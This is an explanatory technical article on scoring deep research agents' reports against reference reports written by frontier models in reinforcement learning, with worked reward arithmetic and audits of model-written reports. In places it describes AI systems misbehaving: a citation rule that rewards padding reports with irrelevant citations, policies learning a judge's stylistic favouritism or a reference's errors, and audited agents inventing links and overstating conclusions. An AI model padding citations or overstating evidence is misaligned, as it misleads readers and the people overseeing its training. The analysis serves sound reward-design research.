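# Using research reports written by strong AI models as references in reinforcement learning rewards

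## Why developers score research reports against reports written by other models

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys how developers train these systems and separates questions with a short objective answer from open questions that call for a full report. Open questions are harder to train on because they have no answer key. Many developers therefore have a second language model grade the agent's reports by comparing them with a finished report on the same question. The finished report often comes from a frontier model, one of the strongest commercial systems of the day.

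### How a judge's score trains a model

Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and score. The model in training is the *policy*, and one round of training goes like this:

1. The training program picks a question, for example how European cities have changed their parking rules since 2015 and whether traffic fell.
2. The policy works on the question several times over. Each attempt ends in a report, and each attempt that receives a reward is a *rollout*. The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random, so one may begin with Paris and another with a survey of forty cities.
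3. A second language model, the *judge*, reads the reports and scores them. The score becomes the reward.
4. The training program adjusts the policy's internal numbers so that the choices behind the better-scoring reports become more likely and the choices behind the worse ones less likely.

The policy has to learn how to split up the question, which evidence to trust and when to stop, and its only feedback may be a single score at the end. If that score is uninformative, the policy learns nothing from hours of computing.

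A report can only score better relative to a baseline. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses the average score of all rollouts on the same question as the baseline and rewards each rollout according to how far it scores above or below that average. Suppose four reports on parking score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the policy more likely to write reports like the first and less likely to write reports like the last. If all four score 0.9 instead, every difference from the average is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that question, however good the reports are.

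### Why a report has no answer key

For a mathematics problem or a factual question, a program can compare the policy's final answer with a stored one. The survey by Li and colleagues stresses how little this training requires. The developer needs only the question, the correct answer and a reliable way to compare the two, without any record of how an expert would have searched.

A long report can't be checked against a correct answer, and two reports are hard to compare. Two good reports on parking might study different cities, weigh the same traffic counts differently and reach different recommendations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of 100 research tasks in 22 fields, says a definitive ground truth for such questions is "almost impossible" to establish.

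Some parts of a report can be checked. For the same benchmark, Du and colleagues built a procedure in which a model extracts each statement together with the web page cited for it, fetches the page and decides whether it supports the statement. The share of supported statements is the report's citation accuracy. This check catches invented citations, but Li, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepResearch Bench II* that a page can support a statement and still be wrong, for instance when an unofficial source repeats a false figure. A citation check also doesn't show whether the report left out the most important study on the subject.

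So a judge has to grade the reports, and the simplest method is to show it one report at a time and ask for a score. Du and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, and the judge gave uniformly high scores that hid real differences in quality. This is an observation from early runs, not a measured result, but Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Writing-RL*, a method for training models to write long texts. They describe scores for single texts as noisy and poor at distinguishing good texts from better ones.

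Developers probably use reference reports because a fluent, well-organized report with forty citations fits almost any general description of a good report, so a judge scoring it alone has little reason to give it less than eight out of ten. This is a nuisance for a leaderboard and a bigger problem for GRPO, which learns from score differences within a group of reports. If four reports all score nine, the policy has nothing to learn from, and any small differences in score may come from noise in the judge rather than from the reports.

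### What a reference report does and who writes it

A *reference report* is a report on the same question as the rollout being scored. The judge either sees it while scoring or uses criteria that someone drew from it beforehand. Comparing a rollout with a reference is usually easier to do consistently than judging the rollout on its own.

Developers use the reference in different ways. Lei and colleagues use *pairwise comparison*: the judge reads the reference and the policy's text and picks the better one, and the policy receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Language-model judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, once in each order, to cancel out the bias. But Lei and colleagues always put the policy's text second, which halves the number of comparisons and means the policy must write well enough to win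 from the worse position.

In RACE, a method from Du and colleagues, the judge first writes weighted criteria for the task under four headings (comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability). It then scores both the report and the reference on every criterion. The report's final score is its total divided by the sum of the two totals.

A third design converts the reference in advance into a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one without needing to see the reference. In DeepResearch Bench II, the criteria contain specific content from the source. One criterion is that the report traces the loss of labour in small cities to a mismatch in the structure of jobs, whereas a looser rubric would require only that the report give reasons for the loss. A judge can apply the specific version without knowing anything about small cities.

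A single fixed reference serves as an *anchor* when every rollout for a question is compared against it. All the scores in a GRPO group are then on the same scale, and a report that narrowly beats the anchor should score higher than one that loses to it badly.

The reference can come from a human expert. For DeepResearch Bench II, Li and colleagues searched journals, leading conferences and institutional publications for open-access review articles on suitable questions, and kept 132.

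Reference reports can also come from frontier models. Du and colleagues had people with doctorates or more than five years of practice in the field propose the tasks for their benchmark, but they took the reference reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research as it stood in April 2025. They could not confirm whether Google changed the product while they were collecting the reports. Lei and colleagues collected references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1.

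The remaining source of references is the policy itself, usually as it was before training. Lei and colleagues included the starting policy's answer among the references for each question. The four outside models generally wrote better than the starting policy. If the policy lost every comparison, its reward would always be zero, and it would learn as little as if it won every time. A reference at its own level gives it some early wins to learn from.

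### What the references cost

Developers use frontier models to write references mainly because they are cheap, and *Writing-RL* reports its costs in unusual detail. It trained small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) to write essays, business documents and fiction without searching the web, but the training loop is the same as for a research agent.

Lei and colleagues report spending $608.71 on API fees to generate references, of which $375.52 went to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (The four items they list add up to ten dollars less than the reported total.) They also used about 76 hours of GPU time to produce the starting policy's own answers and to run a local model that scored the candidates. They kept 3,000 questions, so the fees come to about 20 cents per question for four references. They pay these fees only once, because every later training run can use the same references.

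Developers pay for the judge throughout training. One training run took 24 hours on eight processors and about $53.50 in fees for Qwen-Plus, the model that compared the texts. A run has about 400 steps with 32 rollouts each, or about 12,800 comparisons at roughly 0.4 cents each. Lei and colleagues chose Qwen-Plus partly for its price, $0.40 per million input tokens against $3.00 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with human judgments at a rate of 0.75, compared with 0.82 for Claude and 0.70 for GPT-4o.

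RACE costs more because the judge scores both texts on every criterion. At 2025 prices, Du and colleagues report an average of $0.13 per task with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and between $0.04 (OpenAI's o4-mini) and $0.47 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with other judges. At $0.13, the 12,800 judgments in a run like the one above would cost about $1,660, which is a significant expense for a university group but not for a company.

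Expert labour is on another scale. The articles behind DeepResearch Bench II typically took their authors weeks or months to write. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard page describes the criteria as expert-written, which overstates the case a little. Li and colleagues had a language model extract draft tasks and criteria from each article, and had it try again whenever the article itself failed more than a tenth of the criteria for recall or analysis. Annotators then cleaned up the drafts, and domain experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing and refining them. The result was 9,430 criteria, about 71 per task. (Mercor's public version has 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria.)

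Four hundred hours of expert review over 132 tasks is about three hours per task. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that is about $150 a question, compared with 20 cents for the model-written references in *Writing-RL*. References for research training cost more than 20 cents, because an agent that reads dozens of web pages costs more to run than a model that writes an essay in one pass. But they would have to cost hundreds of times more to reach $150, and the $150 doesn't pay for any new writing. If a developer commissioned a new expert article for each of 3,000 training questions, at a week per article, the work would take about 60 working years.

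A benchmark can work with a hundred or so carefully made tasks, but training takes thousands of questions, so developers have a strong reason to use a model that can write a passable report in minutes.

The providers' terms restrict some of this. OpenAI's services agreement for business customers (May 2025 version) forbids using output to develop AI models that compete with its products, apart from a "Permitted Exception", and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the service to develop competing models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is broader and bars using outputs to train any AI model without the company's prior authorization.

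### Three worries

References written by models are cheap, but they may weaken the reward. The reference's errors and style may enter the reward, so that a report with the correct date loses a point because the reference has the wrong one. The judge may score its own output higher than the quality warrants (*self-preference*), or do the same for output from other models of its developer or lineage (*family preference*). And once the policy writes as well as the reference, nearly all rollouts may get the same reward (*saturation*), which leaves little signal about which behaviors to reinforce.

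## What the scoring formulas imply

Developers can settle some of these concerns with arithmetic before training a model. The formula that computes the reward from the reference determines how high a report can score, when different reports start getting the same score, and how much a correct report loses if the reference is wrong. Developers use four kinds of formula: a ratio of two scores, a win or loss against the reference, a checklist taken from the reference, and a threshold set by the reference.

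The amount by which a rollout beats or misses its group's average in GRPO is called its *advantage*. The MindDR team at the carmaker Li Auto, in its *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), uses this plain difference, with groups of eight. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, also divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread:

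advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With the division, a group that scores 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produces the same advantages as a group that scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Without it, the first group's advantages are one-twentieth as large as the second's. The division therefore compensates for formulas that squeeze scores together, but it enlarges the judge's random errors along with the real differences. It can't help when all the rewards are equal, so a reward for GRPO should vary whenever the answers differ in quality. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes this as a design principle.

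### The RACE ratio

RACE produces a score in five steps:

1. The judge reads the task and gives each of the four headings a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It does this several times, and the program averages the results. In an example from Du and colleagues, on whether to invest in charging stations for electric cars in the suburbs, depth gets 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30, instruction-following 0.20 and readability 0.15.
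2. Under each heading, the judge writes criteria for this particular task and weights those too.
3. A model strips the citations from the report, because long or complicated citation styles can disturb the judge.
4. In a single call, the judge reads the report, the reference and all the criteria, and marks both texts on every criterion. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and allows decimals, and 8 to 10 means excellent.
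5. The program adds up the weighted marks into a total *t* for the report and a total *r* for the reference. The final score is *t*/(*t* + *r*).

Take the question about parking rules, and suppose that comprehensiveness has three criteria: the range of cities (weight 0.5), the traffic data (0.3) and the dates of the rule changes (0.2). A rollout with marks of 8, 6 and 7 gets 4.0 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 7.2 for comprehensiveness. A reference with marks of 8, 9 and 7 gets 8.1. With invented marks for the other headings, and the weights from the charging-station example, the totals come out like this:

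| Heading | Weight | Rollout | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Depth | 0.35 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Weighted total | | 7.26 | 8.13 |

The rollout's score is 7.26/(7.26 + 8.13), or 47.2%. The weights probably matter less than their prominence suggests. Du and colleagues compared RACE with human experts on 300 pairs of reports, and removing all the weights lowered the agreement rate from 71.3% to 71.1%, a difference of less than one pair.

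A report as good as the reference gets 50%. Since *t* can't exceed 10, no report can score above 10/(10 + *r*). This maximum is 55.6% if the reference gets 8, 52.6% if it gets 9, and 62.5% if it gets a mediocre 6. When the reference gets 8, reports ranging from average (a 5) to perfect score between 38.5% and 55.6%.

The policy can keep learning up to the ceiling because the ratio keeps rising, though more slowly as the marks increase. Against a reference with an 8, going from 5 to 6 adds 4.4 percentage points, and going from 9 to 10 adds 2.6. A GRPO version that divides by the standard deviation cancels nearly all of this slowdown. For rollouts with marks of 9.0, 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6, the advantages from the ratio differ from those of the plain marks by about 0.01. Saturation under RACE would have to come from the judge giving every rollout the same mark, such as 9.5, which would make the ratios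 equal.

The judge also marks the reference afresh in every call, so *r* can change from one rollout to the next. Two rollouts that both get an 8 score 51.6% and 48.5% if the judge gives the reference 7.5 in one call and 8.5 in the other. That gap is as wide as the gap between rollouts a full mark apart when the reference mark stays the same. Scoring the reference once and storing the result would avoid this, but the ratio would no longer correct for differences in harshness between calls. With fresh marks, if the judge is 10% harsher in one call, both totals fall and a rollout that matches the reference still gets 50%. Against a stored 8, the same rollout would get 7.2/15.2, or 47.4%. Fresh marks also make the ceiling less firm, since the judge may give the reference a lower mark when it is next to an outstanding rollout.

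The *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* gives a scoring prompt with the same 0–10 scale and side-by-side layout. It calls the main reward the weighted RACE score but doesn't specify whether that includes the division by *t* + *r*. If it doesn't, the 55.6% ceiling doesn't apply, and the reference affects the reward only through the judge's side-by-side comparison.

Because step 3 removes citations, a policy trained on RACE alone gets the same reward for a sourced figure and an unsourced one. The leaderboard doesn't have this problem because Du and colleagues report citation accuracy in a separate column. For training, the MindDR team adds a separate citation reward, the threshold rule discussed below.

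### Win, tie or loss

Lei and colleagues use rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for a win, a tie and a loss. Without ties, the reward has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that a rollout wins. The variance peaks at 0.25 when the policy wins half the time, and falls to 0.09 at a win rate of 0.9 and to 0.0475 at 0.95.

What matters for GRPO is how often a whole group wins or loses together and gives no signal. For eight independent rollouts, the chance is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. Mei and colleagues use groups of four, where the problem is worse:

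| Win rate | Groups of 4 with no signal | Groups of 8 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.70 | 24.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.90 | 65.6% | 43.0% |
| 0.95 | 81.5% | 66.3% |
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% |

The table is symmetric, so a reference that is far too strong wastes as many groups as one that is far too weak. A policy wastes two thirds of its groups of eight whether it wins 5% or 95% of its comparisons.

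The real figures are probably somewhat higher because the win rate differs between questions. For example, if the policy always wins on half the questions and wins 90% of the time on the other half, its average win rate is 95%, but 72% of its groups give no signal.

Some training methods discard uniform groups. One of them is DAPO, which MindDR uses for some of its models. The policy still has to generate all eight reports in a group before the group can be discarded. At a win rate of 0.95, it has to produce about three groups to get one that the update can use.

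The remaining groups also become less trustworthy. At a 95% win rate, most mixed groups contain seven wins and one loss. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the loser an advantage of about −2.6 and each winner about +0.4, so the update mainly pushes the policy away from whatever the loser did. That is useful if the loser really was worse. But if the policy beats the reference every time and the judge gets one comparison in twenty wrong, the recorded win rate is still 95%, a third of the groups still produce an update, and all of those updates come from the judge's mistakes.

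At a 5% win rate the situation reverses, and the lone winner gets +2.6. This may be better for training, because the policy learns more from an example of what to do than from an example of what to avoid. The judge needs to be just as accurate, though, because a few accidental wins would make up most of the signal.

Ties reduce the signal further. When the policy has caught up with the reference, so that wins and losses are equally common, the variance is (1 − *q*)/4, where *q* is the share of ties. If the judge calls half the comparisons ties, the variance is half what it would be without ties.

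The formula also discards the margin. A report that narrowly loses to the reference gets the same 0 as one that ignores the question, so when all eight reports in a group lose, GRPO can't reinforce an excellent report more than a terrible one. RACE keeps the margin, but it relies on the judge's scores being precise.

Lei and colleagues trained mainly with PPO, an older method that uses a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the group average. The same problem arises, because the estimate settles near 1 once the policy nearly always wins, and another win then adds almost nothing. They switch to a stronger reference whenever the policy beats the current one, which pushes *p* back down. Placing the policy's text second has a similar effect. A policy that writes as well as the reference then wins less than half the time, so saturation comes a little later.

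Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the fixed reference. In the simplest form of their method, the judge compares the eight rollouts in a knockout tournament, picking the better of two reports at a time. A rollout gets a point for every round it wins, so the scores are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. One tournament takes seven comparisons. Comparing each rollout with a fixed reference takes eight, and comparing every pair of rollouts takes 28.

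The rewards in a tournament always differ, however good the policy becomes. They differ even when all eight reports are equally good, and the ranking then reflects only the judge's noise. Repeating the tournament and adding up the points averages out some of that noise. The reward also no longer tracks progress, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The average report in a group always beats half of the others, so they have to use an outside benchmark to find out whether the model has improved.

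### The share of a checklist

In the third design the judge never sees a reference report. Mei and colleagues have a model such as GPT-5 or Gemini research the question over many searches, and then turn its findings into yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the share of criteria that the rollout meets:

reward = criteria met / criteria in total

The scoring formula has several variants. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses weighted criteria and lets the judge award half marks. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering* also uses criteria with negative weights and adds them up separately.

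A rollout that meets every criterion gets 1.0, and further findings don't raise the score. If the reference covered six cities and the policy finds a better traffic study from a seventh, the reward is the same with or without that study. Training therefore doesn't encourage the policy to search further than the reference did, and it discourages further searching if the extra material causes the judge to miss a listed item.

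When rollouts score close to the maximum, a checklist loses its signal more gradually than a win-or-loss reward does. Suppose a checklist has 20 items and each rollout meets each item with a 95% chance, independently. The chance that all eight rollouts in a group score a perfect 1.0 is about 0.03%. With a win-or-loss reward and a 95% win rate, all eight would win in about 66% of groups. The checklist scores would typically differ by about 0.05, which is enough signal for a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation.

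Errors in the reference are a more serious problem. If 2 of the 20 items are false, a report that covers all the true items gets 1.0 if it repeats both errors and 0.9 if it gets those points right. Even a report that repeats both errors and misses a true finding gets 0.95, more than the correct report. In a group of four with three correct reports and one that repeats the errors, the average is 0.925, so the update reinforces the wrong report and discourages the correct ones.

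An error in the reference distorts training only if the policy sometimes makes the same error, because GRPO responds only to reward differences between rollouts. If the reference contains an invented traffic figure that appears nowhere else, practically no rollout will contain it, so all of them lose the same 0.05 and the update is unaffected. But if both models find the same popular web page with a wrong date, some rollouts may repeat the date, and the reward will favour them.

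The policy doesn't see the checklist, so it can't copy the false date, but it can learn the habit that led to that error, such as relying on the top search result. Mei and colleagues go through their 1,000 training questions five times, so a policy could also learn some individual errors, though seeing each question only five times limits this.

As the policy improves, errors in the reference account for a growing share of the variance in the reward. If each rollout has a 30% chance of repeating each of the two false items, independently of everything else, those items account for about 9% of the variance early in training, when the policy covers half of the 18 true items. Their share rises to a third when the policy covers 95% of the true items, and to 70% when it covers 99%. By then, rollouts contain nearly all the true items, so their rewards differ mostly because some repeat more of the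 reference's mistakes than others. A rise in reward from 0.95 towards 1.0 may therefore mean that the policy is learning those mistakes.

The fewer items a checklist has, the more a single false item lowers the score. GPT-5's checklists in the study by Mei and colleagues average 24 items, so one false item lowers a correct report's score by about 4 points out of 100. The expert-written checklists used for comparison average about 9 items, so one false item would lower it by about 11. Some items are prohibitions, such as not making a certain claim about the speed of an algorithm. If the model that wrote the checklist is wrong about the claim, a report loses points for stating the truth.

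*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) replaces the judge with a program. The training data are general instructions, not research reports, and the references are answers from GPT-4o-mini. A model extracts key points from the reference and a few keywords for each. For each key point, the program lists the keywords in the order they appear in the reference and in the order they appear in the rollout. It then finds the longest sequence of keywords that both lists share in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the longer list. The content reward is the average of these ratios over the key points.

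This formula can penalize extra material more than missing material. If the reference's keywords are "Paris, 2021, Paris" and a rollout that discusses Paris more fully has "Paris, 2021, Paris, Paris, Paris", the shared sequence has three words and the longer list has five, so the rollout gets 0.6. A rollout that stops after "Paris, 2021" gets 0.67.

This reward deliberately scores how well a rollout matches the reference's style. A model writes small programs that check whether the rollout shares properties of the reference, such as length and formatting, and the final reward is the average of the content and style scores. A rollout with half the content and a perfect style match therefore gets 0.75, while one with all the content that fails every style check gets 0.5.

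Jiang and colleagues use three references for each question and take the best match for each key point. If one reference has the wrong date and another has the right one, a rollout with either date loses nothing, so using several references removes the penalty for the correct date but doesn't reward it over the wrong one. The team also discards a question if the reference itself scores below 0.7 on both parts. This catches badly extracted checklists but not false dates, because the date in the checklist matches the date in the reference.

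Mei and colleagues measure saturation as the share of rewards that are exactly 0 or at least 0.99. They tracked it in a stress test where a model with 30 billion parameters wrote its own checklists, trained on them and then wrote new ones. The share was about 10% after the first round, 5% after the second and 20% after the third. The third figure exceeded their 15% stopping threshold, but they continued. In the fourth round the model's score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7, and in the fifth the training signal disappeared. They attribute the collapse to distortions that build up when a model trains on its own checklists, so the extreme rewards were a warning sign but not necessarily the cause.

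### A threshold set by the reference

The citation rule in the *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* compares counts. A citation is valid if the text it supports is sufficiently relevant to the cited passage. The rule gives a report:

- +0.1 if it has at least 70% as many citations as the reference, and its valid citations alone also reach that number
- −0.1 if it has enough citations but too few valid ones
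- −1 if it has too few citations

With 40 citations in the reference, the threshold is 28. A report with 28 valid citations gets +0.1, and so does one with 80, so the rule has no effect on the update once every rollout in a group has at least 28 valid citations. A report with 27 citations, all valid, gets −1, which is ten times the penalty of −0.1 for a report with 28 citations, none of them valid.

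The team chose the heavy penalty to discourage reports from citing too little, and it probably does. But it rewards dishonesty more than honesty. A policy that struggles to reach 28 good citations gains 0.9 by padding the list with irrelevant ones, and only another 0.2 by making them valid.

How much this distorts the total depends on the rule's weight, which the *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* describes only as tunable. If the weight were 0.1 and the main reward were the RACE ratio, one missing citation could lower the total by 0.11. Improving a report's score from 7 to a perfect 10, against a reference that scored 8, would raise the total by 0.09.

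The threshold also depends on which system wrote the reference, regardless of the reference's quality. Du and colleagues counted an average of 111 supported citations per report from Gemini Deep Research and 41 from OpenAI's product, so 70% thresholds would be 78 and 29. The same policy could clear the threshold easily with one provider's references and get −1 on every question with the other's, in which case the rule again wouldn't separate the rollouts.

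### A judge with a favourite

A judge can favour the reference, or it can favour some of the rollouts, and the two have very different effects on GRPO.

Suppose the judge gives the reference one mark too many because a model from the judge's own family wrote it. Take four rollouts that deserve 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a reference that deserves 8. Without the bias, RACE gives the rollouts 42.9%, 46.7%, 50.0% and 52.9%. When the reference gets a 9 instead, they score 40.0%, 43.8%, 47.1% and 50.0%. Each score falls by about 2.9 points and the gaps between them barely change, so GRPO makes almost the same update. The bias would matter much more on a leaderboard, because the rollout that is as good as the reference now scores below 50%.

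In a win-or-loss reward, the same bias lowers the win rate, which can weaken or strengthen the signal. If the bias cuts the win rate from 0.5 to 0.2, the share of groups of eight with no signal rises from under 1% to 17%. If it cuts the win rate from 0.95 to 0.7, that share drops from 66% to 6%, and training continues for longer than it would with a fair judge. In both cases, a better rollout is still more likely to win than a worse one.

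Favouritism among the rollouts is the more damaging kind. Suppose the judge adds a bonus to any report that resembles its own family's output, perhaps one with a bulleted summary under each heading. In the version of GRPO without the division, and with the judge's plain marks as the reward, the advantage splits into two parts:

advantage = (quality − average quality) + (bonus − average bonus)

For example, one rollout might deserve an 8 and have no such summaries, while another deserves a 7.5 but gets a bonus of 1 for including them. Against a reference that scores 8, RACE gives the better report 50.0% and the worse one 51.5%, so the update pushes the policy towards the worse report.

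If every rollout in a group gets the same bonus, subtracting the group average cancels it. This happens when the policy already writes like the judge's model family in every rollout. The bonus has the strongest effect while only some rollouts use that style, and the effect may fade once the policy has adopted it.

Until then, the bonus has more influence as the policy improves, for the same reason that false checklist items do. If quality within a group has a standard deviation of 0.5 marks and the bonus has an independent standard deviation of 0.25, the bonus accounts for 20% of the total variance. If the rollouts become more alike in quality and their standard deviation falls to 0.1, while the bonus varies as before, the bonus accounts for 86%.

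A checklist leaves less room for either kind of bias. The judge doesn't see a reference it could favour, and bias is less likely to change the answer to a yes-or-no question about a specific fact than a mark out of ten. The judge can still be lenient towards a familiar style when an item is vague.

The reassuring result for a judge that favours the reference holds only if the extra mark is the same in every call. RACE doesn't guarantee this, because the judge marks the reference again beside each rollout. Suppose two rollouts both deserve and get an 8, but the judge gives the reference an 8 beside the one in a familiar style and a 9 beside the one in an unfamiliar style, where the contrast makes the reference look better. The rollouts then score 50.0% and 47.1%, and the policy learns to write in the familiar style although the judge gave both the same mark. A developer can easily check for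 this because the judge outputs the reference's marks in every call. If those marks vary with the rollout's style, the bias affects what the policy learns.

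## What audits find in model-written research reports

The scoring formulas base reward on whatever the reference contains, including its errors, so a developer needs to know how often and in what ways a frontier product's reports are wrong. Several teams have checked such reports since mid-2025. The error rates they found range from 4% to more than 90%, mainly because the teams checked different things. Some checked whether a cited page exists or supports the sentence that cites it. Others checked whether the sentence is true, or whether a conclusion is as cautious as the evidence requires.

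### Links and citations

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses in reports that ten models and products had written for the DeepResearch Bench questions. When an address failed, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. An address that fails and has no archived copy probably never existed, though the archive misses some real pages. Such addresses made up 13.3% of the 11,309 in reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and 3.5% of the 4,121 in OpenAI's. RACE takes its references from the same Google product, whose reports averaged 113 addresses, so a typical reference would contain about 15 that were probably invented.

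Invented links can't change RACE scores directly, because the judge never sees the citations. But they would raise MindDR's citation threshold, the number a rollout needs, from 69 to 79.

A working link can also lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models in the same research program on 130 questions. At least 94% of the links from the frontier models worked, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements. The share supported was 47.7% for GPT-5.4, 48.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 54.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The study used PwC's own program, not commercial research products. Its test was also strict, because a citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, and a sentence failed even if the page just didn't mention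 the point.

Earlier checks of the products themselves gave higher figures. In mid-2025, Du and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 81.4% of cited statements from Gemini Deep Research, 78.0% from OpenAI's product and 90.2% from Perplexity's. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reports collected by hand from the Google and OpenAI websites in July 2025, and found support for 72.9% of the cited statements in Google's reports and 78.9% in OpenAI's.

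The figures depend heavily on the questions. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025), from the phone maker OPPO, used DeepResearch Bench questions that experts had rewritten with more detailed demands. On the same kind of check, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 57.1%, and Perplexity's figure fell to 5.3%. The paper also counts 29 supported citations per Perplexity report, which at a 5.3% rate would mean more than 500 citations in each, so a measurement error is more likely than a real drop of that size.

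Longer searches may leave more statements unsupported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of searches and page visits from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked. References for research training come from searches at the upper end of that range.

### Wrong and missing content

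An unsupported sentence may still be true. To find out, a checker has to look beyond the cited page, as the MiroMind Team (2026) did in *MiroEval*. An agent split each report into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each one, and labelled it right, wrong or unknown. These are the totals for 70 questions:

| Product | Claims per report | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 57 | 4% | 12% |
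| Claude Opus 4.6 Research | 58 | 8% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 80 | 9% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 Deep Research | 79 | 11% | 23% |

On average, a Gemini report therefore had seven or eight wrong claims, and an OpenAI report had two or three. MiroMind sells a competing agent, which came first overall, but that gives it no obvious reason to misrank the others.

Kimi's reports had the most wrong claims of the four, yet they got the highest scores for content and writing of any product except MiroMind's own. A developer who keeps whichever candidate reference a judge likes best may therefore keep one of the less accurate ones.

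ReportBench evaluates statements with and without citations separately. Two Gemini models with web access each voted three times on the uncited statements, and judged 92.2% of Gemini's and 95.8% of OpenAI's correct. These rates are higher than the rates of support for cited statements because a cited statement has to match a particular page, while an uncited one only needs support from the web as a whole.

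Specialist subjects appear to be harder. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that readers can't verify 10–20% of the claims in finance reports from the citations. For example, one report said a British investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives 3 November. In medicine, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares agents' conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which pool the trials on a treatment. Depending on the agent and test conditions, 55–75% of the conclusions from three deep research agents, two from OpenAI and one from Perplexity, included at least one fact that contradicts the review. The share of facts that contradict the review is much lower, because a single one is enough for a conclusion to be counted.

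Model-written reports also leave out relevant material. ReportBench built its questions from published survey articles, which cite 153 sources on average. Gemini's reports included 3.6% of those sources and OpenAI's 3.3%, or about five per question. These percentages overstate how much the reports leave out, because many of a survey's sources support the same point and the agents cited far fewer sources in total (32 for Gemini and 10 for OpenAI).

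Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured coverage of content in *DRBench Pro*. They built trees of linked facts from Wikipedia, turned each link into a yes-or-no criterion, and asked agents questions on the same subjects. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 49%, and the best system, Claude Opus 5 with web search, scored 57%. A checklist drawn from such a report would omit much of the subject.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

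Every sentence in a report can have a supporting page while the conclusion still goes too far. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this *smoothing*: the report turns mixed or conditional findings into one confident statement. They measured it in four steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with any hedges left in.
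2. One agent searches all the cited documents for passages that support each conclusion. A second agent searches the same documents for passages that limit or contradict it.
3. The program groups the passages by the aspect of the conclusion they bear on, so that the judge compares like with like.
4. GPT-5 scores the conclusion from 1 (it matches the evidence) to 5 (it is fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means that the overstatement is material.

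The audit applied this scoring method to seven systems and four sets of questions. For the April 2026 preview version of Gemini Deep Research, 85% to 93% of conclusions scored 3 or more, and 22% to 35% scored 4 or more. About 45% to 60% of conclusions scored 3 or more for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 with web search, compared with about 23% to 32% for two versions of GPT-5.6.

Some reports combined separate findings into a claim that nobody had tested. For instance, one report took three techniques that each speed up a model under particular conditions and concluded that using all three together keeps a very large model fast. Others left out the conditions of an experiment or used conclusive phrases such as "definitively proves". Questions that ask which of two approaches is more promising seemed to make this worse, because the agent picks a side and then leaves out the qualifications.

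The scores are subjective. Two people who scored 73 of the conclusions gave identical scores 58% of the time. In 62% of the cases where the judge gave a 3 or more, one of them agreed that the overstatement was material. If that share holds for Gemini, more than half of its conclusions are still materially overstated.

An older audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and Laban, 2025), similarly found that deep research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search but still gave highly one-sided answers to debate questions.

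### Length, sources and tone

Reports from different products also look different. Singha Roy and colleagues measured the following on 65 questions about AI research:

| System | Median length (words) | Documents per report | Conclusions that match the evidence (score 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 4,860 | 39 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,125 | 22 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,328 | 19 | 19% |
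| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,828 | 9 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,710 | 10 | 37% |

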